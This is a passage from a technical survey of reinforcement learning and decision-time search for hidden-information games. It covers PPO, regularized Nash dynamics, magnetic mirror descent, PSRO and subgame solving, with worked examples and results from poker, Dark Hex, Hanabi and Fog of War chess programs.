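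The advantage estimates describe the policy that played the games, so they become less reliable as the policy changes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, makes several updates from each batch of games but removes the incentive to move far from the old policy. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. PPO maximizes the average of

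min(r · Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â)

where "clip" replaces any r outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose an action with probability 0.30. If the action did well, the objective rises until the new probability reaches 0.36 and is flat after that. If it did badly, the objective is flat below 0.24. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If a good action's probability has dropped to 0.20, the objective still rewards raising it again.

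Most versions of PPO can also add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. In single-player problems, this bonus is usually small and mainly keeps the program trying new actions. It matters much more when information is hidden.

### Why researchers expected cycles

Suppose both players choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper wins 0.25 points per round on average, scissors loses 0.25, and rock breaks even. An update therefore shifts probability from scissors to paper and leaves rock almost unchanged, even though both players choose rock too often. Once paper is common, scissors starts to win. The policy circles the equilibrium without approaching it, and spirals outward unless the steps are very small.

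Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that this also happens in games with more than one move. They studied "follow the regularized leader", a family of learning rules that choose the policy with the best total payoff so far, adjusted by a term that usually favors randomness. In two-player zero-sum games with hidden information whose equilibrium uses every action, almost all such learners repeatedly return arbitrarily close to their starting point. The proof assumes that learning happens in infinitely small steps.

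The average policy still approaches equilibrium, but averaging policies is awkward with neural networks, because averaging two networks' parameters does not generally average their policies. Neural fictitious self-play therefore trains a second network, and Single Deep CFR saves a network from every round. Perolat and colleagues instead wanted the current policy itself to converge.

### Regularized Nash dynamics

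Their solution was to change the game. It became the basis of regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, and works as follows:

1. Give each player a reference policy μ, which at the start chooses every action with equal probability.
2. Charge each player for departing from the reference, and pay the charge to the opponent so that the game stays zero-sum. A player who chooses action a while the opponent chooses b receives r(a, b) − α log(π(a)/μ(a)) + α log(π′(b)/μ′(b)), where π′ and μ′ belong to the opponent and α sets the strength of the charge.
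3. Let both players learn until they reach the equilibrium of this altered game.
4. Make that equilibrium the new reference and repeat.

On average, the penalty equals α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π to μ, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The penalty makes the learners' policies converge instead of cycling, but they converge to the equilibrium of the altered game, which differs from that of the original. Replacing the reference policy μ corrects this.

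Perolat and colleagues illustrate the shift with a game in which each player picks A or B. The first player wins 1 point if both pick A, wins 10 if both pick B, and loses 1 if they differ. In equilibrium, the first player picks A with probability 11/13, or 84.6%. With α = 1 and a uniform reference, the first player picks A only 67.5% of the time in the altered game's equilibrium. Solving the next four altered games, each with the previous solution as its reference, gives 83.5%, 87.9%, 86.9% and 84.9%.

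The penalty never has to shrink in this scheme. Perolat and colleagues proved that each replacement brings the players closer to the true equilibrium by at least as much as the policies moved in that round (both measured in KL divergence). But large networks can't solve each altered game exactly, so in practice the method only approximates these steps.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD) puts the pull into the update itself. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it three years before Ataraxos. Each new policy solves

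π_{t+1} = argmax_π { E_{a∼π}[q_t(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t) }

Here q_t(a) is the value of action a against the opponent's current policy. The first penalty holds the new policy near a fixed policy ρ, the "magnet", and the second holds it near the last policy. A larger α strengthens the magnet, while a larger η allows bigger steps. The solution has a simple form:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) · ρ(a)^{αη} · e^{η q_t(a)}]^{1/(1+αη)}

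For the players who choose rock half the time, we use a uniform magnet and α = η = 0.5. The magnet multiplies the weights of all three moves by the same number, so we can ignore it, and the outer exponent is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The weights are 0.5^0.8 = 0.574 for rock, (0.25 · e^0.125)^0.8 = 0.365 for paper and (0.25 · e^−0.125)^0.8 = 0.298 for scissors. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the last row of the table. The row above it shows the same step with α = 0.

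| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Value of each move, q | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | |
| Next policy, no magnet | 0.498 | 0.282 | 0.220 | 0.278 |
| Next policy, with magnet | 0.464 | 0.295 | 0.241 | 0.223 |

Without the magnet, the step makes the policy easier to exploit, whereas with it the policy ends up playing rock less often and becomes harder to exploit. Near equilibrium, each step multiplies the policy's distance from equilibrium by about 1.04 without the magnet and 0.83 with it.

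Rock-paper-scissors is a convenient case because its equilibrium is the same as the uniform magnet. In the game with A and B, MMD with a uniform magnet and α = 1 would stop at 67.5%, the same point as the first round of R-NaD. Economists call this kind of stopping point a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still make mistakes. To reach the true equilibrium, MMD must either keep moving the magnet toward the current policy, much as R-NaD does, or reduce α over time.

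Sokota and colleagues tested both variants on four small games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker. Both did about as well as CFR or better, using only the current policy, though CFR+ did best overall. In Leduc, MMD reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while the 2020 method of Perolat and colleagues had taken 200,000. The version of MMD that people use with networks applies the update separately at each information set. The convergence proof does not cover this version, but it converged in the tests.

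### Shrinking the penalty and the steps together

The proof for MMD requires η ≤ α/L², where L measures how strongly payoffs respond to a change of policy (in rock-paper-scissors it is 1). Under that condition, each step divides the bound on the remaining error by 1 + ηα. A weaker magnet (smaller α) therefore requires smaller steps (smaller η), and both slow the guaranteed convergence. If L is 1, the bound takes about 230 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value when η = α = 0.1, and about 23,000 when η = α = 0.01.

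If α shrinks while η stays large, the cycling returns. Near the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, the policy moves toward the equilibrium only when η is less than about six times α. With η = 0.1, a magnet strength of α = 0.02 is enough to pull the policy in, but at α = 0.01 it drifts away.

If the steps shrink too fast, the policy stops before it gets anywhere. Suppose that α and η both fall as 1/t. Multiplying the factors 1 + 1/t² over all future steps gives only 3.7, so the bound never promises to reduce the error by more than that, however long training continues. If both fall as 1/√t, the product grows without limit. (This calculation ignores the fact that the target also moves as α falls, which makes fast schedules look better than they are.)

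Training runs with networks show the same sensitivity. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a variant of PPO on a small board game with hidden moves. Its exploitability was 0.086 with a starting penalty of 0.1, 0.232 with 0.02, and 0.107 with 0.2. In a separate test, widening PPO's clipping range from 0.02 to 0.2 raised exploitability from 0.081 to 0.238. Their schedule halves the penalty over 2,000 rounds of training and cuts the policy's learning rate and the clipping range to a quarter, so the policy's steps shrink faster than the stabilizing penalty.

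### Growing a population of opponents

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, deals with cycling by keeping all past policies in a population of opponents. It plays these policies against each other to estimate a payoff table, then computes the equilibrium of the simple game in which each player picks one policy. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to beat that equilibrium mixture, and PSRO adds it to the population.

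In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no new policy can beat it. Plain self-play would go back to rock after scissors, but the population still contains paper, which beats rock.

The finished player picks one of its policies at random before each game and follows it to the end. As in fictitious play, exploitability eventually goes to zero, but adding each policy requires a best response that takes a lot of computation, and the number of policies added can be very large. A long game offers many places to randomize, and a mixture of a few fixed policies covers only a few combinations of choices.

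### Seven thousand training runs

By 2022 there were many specialized methods for hidden information, and papers usually mentioned PPO only as a baseline that lost. Sokota and colleagues, for example, built MMD by modifying a standard PPO program, and it clearly beat ordinary PPO and neural fictitious self-play in two games. But they had tuned α and η for MMD and left the other two methods on default settings.

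Rudolph and colleagues suspected that the settings explained much of PPO's poor record. Like MMD's formula, PPO increases expected reward, rewards randomness, and limits the size of each update. They hypothesized that well-tuned policy-gradient methods of this kind match or beat deep learning methods built on fictitious play, populations of best responses, or CFR.

They tested this on five games that were large enough to challenge networks but small enough for exploitability to be calculated exactly. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players can't see each other's marks and discover one only by trying to play on its square. Dark Hex hides moves in the same way, but the goal is to connect opposite sides of a 3×3 board of hexagons. They used two versions of each game. In the "classical" version, a player who hits an occupied cell tries another, and in the "abrupt" version, the player loses the turn.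 In the fifth game, liar's dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players make increasingly high claims about all four dice until one challenges the other.

| Game | Positions | Information sets | Value to first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
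| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

Most earlier papers measured exploitability on Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. Rudolph and colleagues tried to compute a best response in each of five larger games using OpenSpiel, the standard software library for this research, but it ran out of memory on all five, on a machine with 256 gigabytes.

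Their own program gives a weight to each sequence of a player's observations and actions. The weight is the product of the probabilities that the player's strategy assigns to those actions. Each player's list of weights is about a thousand times shorter than the game tree. If x and y are the two players' lists and A holds the payoffs, the average result is xᵀAy. To find the best reply to y, the program computes Ay, then works backward from the end of the game and picks the best action at each information set. A is too large to store, so the program generates its entries as needed. The whole calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds.

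The study compared seven algorithms. Three were generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO. The others were R-NaD, neural fictitious self-play, PSRO and the CFR-based ESCHER. Each algorithm played each game with 50 randomly varied settings and three random seeds, for 5,250 runs. The five best settings for each combination of algorithm and game were then run with ten fresh seeds, for another 1,750 runs, so that a lucky run in the first stage could not decide the result. Every run lasted 10 million steps, and together they took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

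The three generic methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. R-NaD and neural fictitious self-play came close in some games but were usually worse. ESCHER was not competitive in any game. PSRO did very badly in most games. In phantom tic-tac-toe and both abrupt board games, at least half of its settings had an exploitability of about 0.99 or higher, which means an adversary who knows the policy wins nearly every game. Training each new member of the population for longer did not help. PSRO's occasional successes came in classical Dark Hex, where the first player has a winning strategy that requires no randomness. Direct matches between the algorithms produced a similar ranking.

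The settings mattered a great deal. Policy-gradient methods did best on average with an entropy bonus, which rewards random play, between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01, so anyone who tried PPO with the usual defaults used at most a fifth of the bonus that worked best.

Rudolph and colleagues say they have not proved their hypothesis. They tested only the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, though both have many later variants, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm would have kept improving after 10 million steps. The search for settings may also have favored the generic methods. It varied default values by factors of up to eight, and the default entropy bonus was 0.05, taken from the MMD work, so these methods started inside the good range. The defaults for neural fictitious self-play came from an example written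 for Leduc. Unsuitable defaults are less likely to explain ESCHER's poor results, since many of its defaults were its inventors' settings for phantom tic-tac-toe and a larger Dark Hex. The results are strong evidence that PPO had been underestimated, but weaker evidence about the exact ranking.

### What small games cannot show

A table still solves these five games far better than a network. After 512 iterations, discounted CFR had an exploitability of about 0.001 in abrupt Dark Hex and 0.0004 in abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe. The best networks in Fan and Farina's later tests reached about 0.07 and 0.09 in the same two games. Networks are useful in games too large for a table, where nobody can calculate exploitability exactly.

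Playing well in very small games like Leduc also depends on getting probabilities exactly right. In Stratego, nearly every position is new, and a program needs generally good play more than precision. The five larger games are a better test, but four of them are played on nine cells, and the abrupt versions last at most 18 moves. Results from them are little guide to games with hundreds of moves, where it is much harder to work out which decision caused the result. R-NaD's mediocre results here therefore do not show that it was a poor choice for DeepNash.

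### Noise in the advantage estimates

A policy can also fail to improve because its advantage estimates are too noisy. PPO usually relies on generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which uses a second network, the critic, to predict the final result from each position. After every move, GAE computes a surprise:

δ_t = reward + V(next position) − V(current position)

The estimated advantage of a move is its surprise, δ_t, plus the surprises of all later moves, with decreasing weights: δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + … A common value for λ is 0.95. The later terms help correct errors in the critic's estimates.

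Fan and Farina pointed out in May 2026 that these later terms add noise even when the critic is perfect. When a player randomizes between actions of different value, each choice produces a surprise, and GAE attributes part of it to every earlier move. This noise fades in single-player problems as the policy becomes more certain, but it persists in games of hidden information because the equilibrium policy stays random.

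Matching pennies shows how hidden information makes advantage estimates noisy. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the second cannot see the first's choice. The first player wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ. If the second player picks each side half the time, the true advantage of heads is 0, but GAE with λ = 1 estimates it as +1 in half the games and −1 in the other half. If the second player could see the first player's choice, they would always choose the opposite side and there would be no noise.

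Their remedy, Q-boosting, trains the critic to predict a value Q for every available action. The value V of a position is then the average of these predictions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The estimated advantage becomes

Â = Q(s, a) − V(s) + δ⁺_t + λδ⁺_{t+1} + …, with δ⁺ = reward + V(next position) − Q(current position, chosen action)

Because Q already accounts for the chosen action, a perfect critic leaves every δ⁺ at zero, and the estimate is correct. A real critic makes errors, so the method replaces one source of error with another. Fan and Farina proved that this is an improvement when the critic is accurate enough. The critic also takes all the hidden information as input, which is acceptable because the critic is used only in training. Fan and Farina call PPO with this change variance-reduced policy optimization (VRPO).

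They tested VRPO on liar's dice and the two abrupt board games, with five seeds per method, and report exploitability more than 15% below that of PPO, MMD, PPG and MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic also sees everything. The extra computation was between 4% and 7% per round. However, the penalty for departing from random play started at 0.1, which suited VRPO best, while nearly all the other methods did better at 0.05. When each method gets the best of the four penalties that Fan and Farina tried, the gap narrows:

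| Game | VRPO | Best other method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 0.086 | 0.095 (MAPPO) | 9% |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 0.089 | 0.103 (MAPPO) | 14% |
| Liar's dice | 0.099 | 0.102 (PPO) | 3% |

The standard errors are between 0.002 and 0.007, so the difference in liar's dice could easily be chance. VRPO was also the most exploitable of the five methods in all three games when the penalty was only 0.02. The flaw in GAE follows from the mathematics, but the measured benefit of removing it in these games is modest.

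VRPO also did well in two much larger games. In Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players cooperate against a third, it beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, by 0.152 points per game over 100,000 deals. It overtook PerfectDou after about 40% as many training steps and learned only from final results, without the hand-designed training signal that PerfectDou used. The two programs differ in more than their advantage estimates, so the match does not show how much Q-boosting contributed.

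In two-player no-limit hold'em, VRPO played a million hands against Slumbot, a strong program based on CFR, and won 33 milli-big-blinds per hand, with a margin of error of 19. Fan and Farina don't consider this a decisive win. But VRPO learned to play in 63 hours on four consumer graphics cards and did not search during play.

For this match they sharpened the policy's probabilities, making likely actions more likely and rare ones rarer. The penalty that stabilizes training also keeps some probability on bad actions, such as opening a hand by betting every chip, so the trained policy would occasionally have chosen them. Sharpening is the simplest way to remove such mistakes, but it also changes how often the program chooses each good action. Fan and Farina suggest that search during play could remove the mistakes more carefully.

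## Looking ahead when the true position is unknown

Chess programs improve their play with decision-time search, which is extra computation on the current position. They look some moves ahead, estimate the value of each position they reach, and work backward to the move that leads to the best one. This works because a chess position has the same value however the players reached it, but that isn't true in games with hidden information.

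### A lookahead that finds only zeros

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem using a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win or loss involving scissors counts for two points instead of one. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against this mix, every move earns zero on average. Rock, for example, loses one point to paper 40% of the time and wins two points from scissors 20% of the time.

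Suppose the first player writes down a move, and the second player chooses without seeing it. A chess-style program playing first looks one move ahead and gives each of the three resulting positions its equilibrium value. All three values are zero, so playing rock every time scores the same as the 40-40-20 mix. But an opponent who expects rock every time will play paper, which makes the position after rock worth −1. It was worth zero only because the first player would also have chosen paper and scissors at the right rates. The value of a position therefore depends on what the players would have done in positions that did not occur.

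### Guessing the hidden cards

Another approach, called determinization, is to guess the hidden cards, solve the game as if all cards were face up, repeat this for many guesses, and pick the action that does best on average. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) notes that this has often worked well but is not guaranteed to approach optimal play.

In Kuhn poker, a program that guesses the hidden card and then plans as if the cards were face up never bluffs. Suppose it plays second and holds the jack, and the first player has checked. The first player has either the queen or the king, and with the cards face up would call a bet with either one. Betting the jack therefore loses two chips and checking loses one, so the program checks no matter how many guesses it makes. Never bluffing costs the second player one ninth of a chip per hand.

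Treating a hidden-information game as open can also make a position look better than it is. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, a second player who could see the first player's move would win every round, earning one point against rock and two against paper or scissors. If the first player chose moves at the equilibrium frequencies, the second player would average 1.6 points per round, but the true value of the game is zero.

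### Solving part of a game safely

A blueprint is a strategy computed before play, such as the solution of an abstraction. Subgame solving improves the blueprint during play by recomputing the strategy in finer detail for the part of the game the players have reached. In poker, a subgame contains everything that can follow a given sequence of bets and public cards, for every hand either player might hold.

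The right strategy in a subgame can depend on the rest of the game. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a coin toss that only the first player sees. The first player can either sell the coin or play on. Selling gains them $0.50 if the coin landed heads and loses them $0.50 if it landed tails. If they play on, the second player guesses which side came up, and the first player loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

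The second player should guess heads 25% of the time. Playing on with heads then earns the first player 0.75 − 0.25 = $0.50 on average, and playing on with tails loses $0.50, so playing on is no better than selling in either case. If the two selling prices were swapped, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the rules of the guessing stage would be the same.

Suppose the program plays second and has a poor blueprint, in which the first player plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The second player guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays the first player a dollar. The simplest way to improve on this, called unsafe subgame solving, is to assume that the first player followed the blueprint. The coin is then heads with probability 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 60%, so the program always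 guesses heads. But the first player can now average $0.75 by selling every heads and playing on with every tails, compared with at most $0.50 against the blueprint.

Safe subgame solving holds fixed both the blueprint outside the subgame and the amount that the opponent could have won inside it with each possible hand. Here those amounts are $0 for heads and $0.50 for tails. The program then solves a modified subgame in which the opponent can take that amount and leave instead of entering. The new strategy can't let the opponent win more with any hand than before, so the strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

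Guessing heads anywhere between 50% and 75% of the time meets both limits. A method called Maxmargin chooses the strategy with the largest minimum improvement across the opponent's possible hands, which here means guessing heads 62.5% of the time. Brown and Sandholm's refinement, Reach subgame solving, also accounts for what the opponent gave up to reach this point. An opponent who plays on with heads has turned down $0.50, so the program can let the opponent win more with heads and defend better against tails.

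| Second player's strategy | Guesses heads | Best average result for the first player |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 50% (forfeits 25%) | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 100% | $0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | $0.375 |
| Maxmargin with Reach | 50% | $0.25 |
| Equilibrium | 25% | $0 |

### Libratus

These techniques were a key part of Libratus, the first program to defeat top professionals at heads-up no-limit hold'em. In practice, Brown and Sandholm relaxed the guarantee by replacing the amounts the opponent could win against the blueprint with estimates of what each hand would earn if both sides played well. If none of these estimates is off by more than Δ, Maxmargin's exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that changing the subgames could achieve. A crude abstraction can supply good estimates even when its strategy is bad. An abstraction 0.02% of the size of no-limit flop hold'em produced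 a strategy for the first seat that an opponent could beat by 112 milli-big-blinds per hand, but its estimate of the game's value was 35, compared with a true value of about 37.

They measured the exploitability of several methods in simplified poker games, in milli-big-blinds per hand:

| Method | Flop hold'em, 30,000 buckets | Turn hold'em, 20,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 41.4 | 345.5 |
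| Unsafe solving | 396.8 | 79.3 |
| Safe solving, original version | 23.1 | 251.8 |
| Estimated values plus refinements | 9.8 | 72.6 |

Unsafe solving did surprisingly well in most of the games tested, but in one version of flop hold'em it made a fairly good strategy almost ten times more exploitable.

Search also solved a problem with bets that were not in the blueprint. If the blueprint included a bet of $100 and the opponent bet $101, older programs treated the bet as $100. With nested subgame solving, the program adds the actual bet to the game and computes a new response each time the opponent makes such a bet.

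In January 2017, Libratus beat four heads-up poker specialists by 147 milli-big-blinds per hand, with a standard deviation of 39, which puts the margin 3.8 standard deviations above zero. It used a stored strategy early in each hand and searched only towards the end.

### DeepStack

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, describe a program that has no blueprint for the full game. DeepStack solves the current situation again at every decision and discards the solution once it has acted. This is called continual re-solving. Between decisions, it keeps only two lists. The first, its range, gives the probability that it holds each possible hand, judging by its actions so far. The second gives an upper limit on what the opponent can expect to win with each of their possible hands. These limits do the same job as the amounts the opponent can take in safe subgame solving. The lists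 change as follows:

- *After its own action*, DeepStack updates its range by Bayes' rule, so hands with which it would rarely have taken that action become less likely. It takes the opponent's new values from the solution it has just computed.
- *After a new public card*, it removes the hands that the card makes impossible and takes the opponent's values for that card from its last solution.
- *After the opponent's action*, it changes nothing.

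DeepStack therefore doesn't need a model of how the opponent plays, and unusual bets need no special treatment.

Solving every situation to the end of the hand would take too long, so DeepStack looks only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the rest. The network takes both players' ranges, the public cards and the pot size, and gives a value for every hand each player could hold, because a single value per position would fail, as it did in rock-paper-scissors. DeepStack solves the situation with CFR and runs the network again in every round of CFR, because the ranges change with the policies. The network learned from about 11 million random poker situations and their computed solutions.

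If the network's error is less than ε and each solution uses T rounds of CFR, DeepStack's exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But this guarantee requires the program to consider every possible bet. To play at human speed, DeepStack considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes, and betting everything. This reduces each calculation to about 10 million decision points and less than five seconds, but the theorem no longer applies.

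Late in 2016, DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries and won 492 milli-big-blinds per hand, more than four standard deviations above zero. A statistical method that removes much of the luck put the margin at 486, more than 20 standard deviations above zero. Professionals consider 50 a sizable margin. Only 11 players finished the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin and led the eleventh by an estimated 70, though that lead could have been chance.

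DeepStack's margin was more than three times Libratus's, but the margins don't show which program was stronger because the opponents differed. Libratus played four specialists in this form of poker, while DeepStack played volunteers who described themselves as professionals, and only the top three of them could win a prize.

### Treating beliefs as the position

DeepStack's network learned from random situations, many of which would never come up in real play, whereas AlphaZero learned from positions in its own games. To do the same in poker, Brown and colleagues replace the position with a public belief state, which consists of everything both players can see, plus the probability that each player holds each possible hand, given the policies they are following.

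In Kuhn poker, the same check by the first player can lead to different belief states, depending on that player's policy. Under the equilibrium policy with α = 0, the first player checks every card, so the check reveals nothing and all three cards remain equally likely. Under the one with α = 1/3, they check two thirds of their jacks, every queen and no kings, so after a check their card is a jack with probability 40% and a queen with probability 60%.

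Brown and colleagues explain the idea with a card game in which each player holds one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, neither player looks at their card. On each turn, the player announces how likely they would be to take each action with each possible card, and a referee who can see the cards picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for the card the player holds. This game is strategically the same as the original, but neither player knows anything that the other doesn't. A position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each action with each card.

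Their program, ReBeL, trains by self-play on belief states:

1. From the current belief state, it builds a game tree a few actions deep.
2. It solves this tree with many rounds of CFR. In each round, a value network estimates what every hand is worth in the belief states at the edge of the tree.
3. It stores the values it found for the starting belief state as a training example for the network.
4. It picks one of the CFR rounds at random, uses that round's policies to move to a belief state at the edge of the tree, and starts again from there.

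In a real match, ReBeL has no access to its opponent's policy, so it can't compute the true belief state. Assuming that the opponent plays the computed solution can lead to heavy losses. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, CFR might find rock 40.01%, paper 39.99% and scissors 20% for the first player. Always playing paper is then a best reply for the second player, by a tiny margin, but a first player who anticipates this can play scissors and win two points every time. ReBeL avoids this by picking a random CFR round and assuming that everyone followed that round's policies. The choice in any one hand may be poor, but over many hands the random choices average out to an approximate equilibrium.

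ReBeL played 7,500 hands of no-limit hold'em against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four professionals against Libratus. It won by 165 milli-big-blinds per hand with a standard deviation of 69, which puts the result 2.4 standard deviations above zero. Libratus had beaten Kim by 29 with a standard deviation of about 78, so the gap between the two programs could easily be due to luck.

Student of Games, by Schmid and colleagues, also learns values for belief states, but it adds positions to its search tree where they seem most relevant. It re-solves safely, as DeepStack does. It can also search longer in a match than it did in training, whereas ReBeL's guarantee requires the same search in both.

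The same algorithm, Student of Games, learned chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive whose location they see only in certain rounds. In poker, it beat Slumbot by 7 milli-big-blinds per hand over 3.1 million hands, with a margin of error of 3. In Scotland Yard, it won 55% of its games against PimBot, the previous best program, using 400 simulations per search to PimBot's 10 million. PimBot relies on determinization, and it did no better with 10 million simulations than with 1 million. Student of Games did worse in Go, where it won only 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero. Schmid and colleagues suspect that CFR uses search less efficiently than AlphaZero's method when nothing is hidden.

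### Too many possibilities to list

These programs must do calculations for every hand a player might hold. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands, so a network needs 2,652 probabilities to describe both players' beliefs. Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, and listing them at a billion per second would take more than a million times the age of the universe.

The problem is worst when the players have little public information. In Dark Hex, almost the only public fact is how many turns have passed. A subgame must then include every situation that could arise by that turn, which makes it nearly as hard to solve as the whole game.

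### Fog of War chess

In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces occupy or can move to, and they win by capturing the opponent's king. The positions consistent with what one player has seen usually number no more than a million. But the opponent is also uncertain about what that player has seen, and so on. Including everything that one player might think the other might think can produce a set of 10^18 positions. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, developed an approach that ignores most of these positions.

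Their program, Obscuro, cuts this chain short. It keeps a list of every position that could be the true one, and each turn it adds a random sample of at most a few hundred of them to the game tree left over from its last move. It removes any position that the opponent must already know Obscuro has ruled out. It then alternates between solving the remaining game with predictive CFR+ and extending the tree where play is likely to go, until time runs out. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) calls this approach knowledge-limited subgame solving, in contrast to the common-knowledge methods used in poker.

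The positions that Obscuro removes can affect the right decision, so this search has no general guarantee of safety, but it has worked well in practice. Obscuro scored 85.1% in 1,000 games against the previous best program and won 97 of 100 games against human players of varying skill. It then beat the top-ranked player by 16 games to 4. If the two were equally strong and the games were independent, a result at least this one-sided would occur 1.2% of the time. The match used a fast time limit of three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, which is normal for this game.

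Obscuro did not learn from the rules alone. It uses the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the positions at the edge of its search as if nothing were hidden. This is possible because Obscuro's game, Fog of War chess, is similar to ordinary chess. The same method isn't available for Stratego, which has no equivalent of Stockfish.

### Search as one more learning step

Sokota, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, avoid solving subgames altogether. Training improves a policy through a long series of small updates, so a program can improve its next decision by making one more update there. They call a search method update-equivalent to a learning algorithm if, for any starting policy, it chooses actions with the same probabilities that the algorithm would use after one more round of learning. The search works as follows:

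1. Sample a possible true position from a belief model, which assigns probabilities to what is hidden given what the player has seen.
2. From that position, try each legal action and play the game to the end, with both sides following the current policy.
3. Repeat until time runs out, and average the results for each action.
4. Use these averages to update the policy at this one decision, then choose an action from the new policy.

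The amount of computation depends on how many positions the program samples, not on how many are possible. The program computes nothing for hands that the player doesn't hold.

This method also guesses the hidden cards, but it doesn't reveal them to the simulated players. In the Kuhn poker example, the program again holds the jack, this time against a first player who uses the equilibrium policy with α = 1/3. That player always bets the king, so after a check they must hold the queen. In the simulated games, they can't see the jack, so they call a bet two thirds of the time and fold one third. Betting the jack therefore earns an average of (1/3)(1) + (2/3)(−2) = −1, the same as checking, so the program has no reason to stop bluffing. If the opponent folded the queen more often, betting would earn more and the update would make bluffing more likely.

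The update has to be gradual, because a program that took the action with the higher average would bluff with every jack or with none, depending on small errors in its estimates. For competitive games, Sokota and colleagues use the update from magnetic mirror descent, which they justify by its good convergence in experiments. For cooperative games, they use the same update without the magnet, and they proved that small enough steps never make the team's policy worse.

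The strongest results are for Hanabi, a cooperative card game. In the ordinary two-player version, which has a maximum score of 25, the new search method raised a learned policy's average from 24.24 to 24.62 and took about two seconds per move. The best search based on public beliefs also scored 24.62 but took 180 seconds. When each player held seven cards instead of five, the new method scored 24.28 and the best alternative scored 24.18.

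The competitive tests were more limited. Sokota and colleagues started with a policy that plays at random and gave the search only ten possible positions. Search lowered a trained adversary's success against this player, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 74 to 50 in abrupt Dark Hex and from 78 to 50 in phantom tic-tac-toe. But a trained adversary scored only 34 and 37 in these games against a policy that used no search and had been trained with magnetic mirror descent for a million steps. Adding search to that policy tended to improve its results in direct matches, though Sokota and colleagues did not report how exploitable the combination was.

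### What search adds to a policy and needs from it

A policy network must handle every situation in the game with a fixed number of parameters, so it will be inaccurate in many of them. Search uses extra computation on the current situation. In Fog of War chess, Obscuro scored 56.4% with 1/8 of a second per move against a copy with 1/16 of a second, but only 52.3% with 16 seconds per move against a copy with 8.

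Search still depends on good estimates of what happens beyond the moves it examines. Zhang and Sandholm replaced the Stockfish evaluation in Obscuro with a simple formula that counts pieces and visible squares, and the original Obscuro scored 81.9% against the new version. The new version still scored 55% against the previous best program, so better search made up for a much worse evaluation.

In update-equivalent search, the learned policy supplies these estimates by playing out the simulated games. It also determines what the belief model learns, because inferring an opponent's cards from their actions requires knowing how they would have played other cards. If search changes the players' behavior too much, those beliefs become wrong. In seven-card Hanabi, larger updates helped at first, but then the gains shrank, and the largest updates made play worse than no search. Sokota and colleagues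 later used this kind of search in Ataraxos, with a belief network that learned from the program's own games.

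## Stratego and Generals.io: two games learned from wins and losses

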